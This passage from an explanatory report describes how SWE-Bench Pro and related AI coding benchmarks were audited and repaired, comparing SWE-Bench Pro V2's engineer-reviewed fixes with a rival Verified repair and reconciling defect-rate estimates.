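
Sometimes only a new instruction would help. The team specified file formats and locations, and added limits such as using only GIMP's built-in features.

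XLANG Lab concluded that benchmark builders should set aside far more time for maintenance and monitor their tasks automatically. It also noticed that outsiders have little reason to report faults, because someone who finds a broken task can just fix their own copy. The fault then remains for everyone else.

### SWE-Bench Pro V2

A later repair of SWE-Bench Pro followed almost the opposite rule to XLANG Lab's, which keeps the agent's assignment the same. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, published in October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) changed instructions but, to keep the standard for passing the same, refused to change a test to make it agree with an instruction. If the fault lay in the tests, they usually discarded the task. They argue that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures.

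After two earlier rounds of repairs, Dan and colleagues used models to search for remaining faults in all 731 public tasks. The first audit compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution. The second ran four combinations of model and agent software on every task, then used a model to classify each failure as the agent's fault or the task's. The two audits flagged 200 tasks in total. The second found 39 that the first had missed, because some faults show up only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

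Twenty-three contracted engineers then reviewed every flag, working in programming languages they use professionally. They spent 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost about $40,000, not counting the project team's own time. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, so acting on the models' reports without review would have changed or removed many tasks unnecessarily.

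Dan and colleagues tested their corrected instructions by blind re-implementation. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new instruction alone. The team accepted the correction only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a demanding form of the equivalent-solution test, because the engineer couldn't copy the reference solution's choices. But it covers only one alternative solution, and another engineer might have made different choices.

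In one task, an agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. If the computer can't read an application's name, the hidden test requires the name of its folder without ".app" ("Sample" for "Sample.app"). The original instruction didn't mention removing ".app", and no agent had passed in the team's earlier runs. After the engineers added this detail to the instruction, all five systems in a later comparison solved the task.

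Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks in the final version (99.4%), and at least one agent solved every task. The best score was 80.3% when OpenAI audited the original tasks in July. Repairs and removals account for some of the rise, and better agents may too.

A score of 99.4% is strong evidence that the tests now reject very little correct work, but it doesn't measure how much wrong work they accept. The engineers discarded 33 tasks whose tests were inadequate and added one condition to another task, but they wrote no new tests. Since TestJack had found missed requirements in 29.2% of passing attempts on the original benchmark, some lenient tests probably remain.

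The repair also came late, as the top agents now score so close to 100% that the full set hardly distinguishes them. Dan and colleagues selected 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these don't reliably separate the top four agents.

### Why 66% and 30% count different things

Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. They counted every task that they removed or whose own files they changed, even slightly. OpenAI had estimated that about 30% of the same tasks were broken, but it counted only those with a serious flaw.

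| Main reason for the change | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

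For 223 of the repaired tasks, the team changed only files that control how the tests run or how the grader reads their results. Often, it made the grader run only the relevant tests instead of all of the project's tests. This prevents crashes and timeouts, but the grader may already have graded the tasks that needed this change correctly most of the time. The 21 tasks in the "Other" row had no confirmed defect.

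Without those 223 and 21 tasks, 236 remain, or 32% of the benchmark, which is between the 27.4% and 34.1% from OpenAI's two reviews. The match is only approximate, because some of the 223 tasks may have had serious grading faults, and some of the missing details in the 119 repaired instructions may have been easy for agents to guess.

Another team released a rival repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, at about the same time. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the team started with 119 tasks publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too narrow. The team checked its changes by running models on the revised tasks instead of asking engineers to solve them blind. This probably took much less human work, but starting from public reports misses unreported faults. The two repairs also produced different sets of tasks, so anyone reporting a SWE-Bench Pro score now needs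 to say whether it comes from the original, V2 or Verified.
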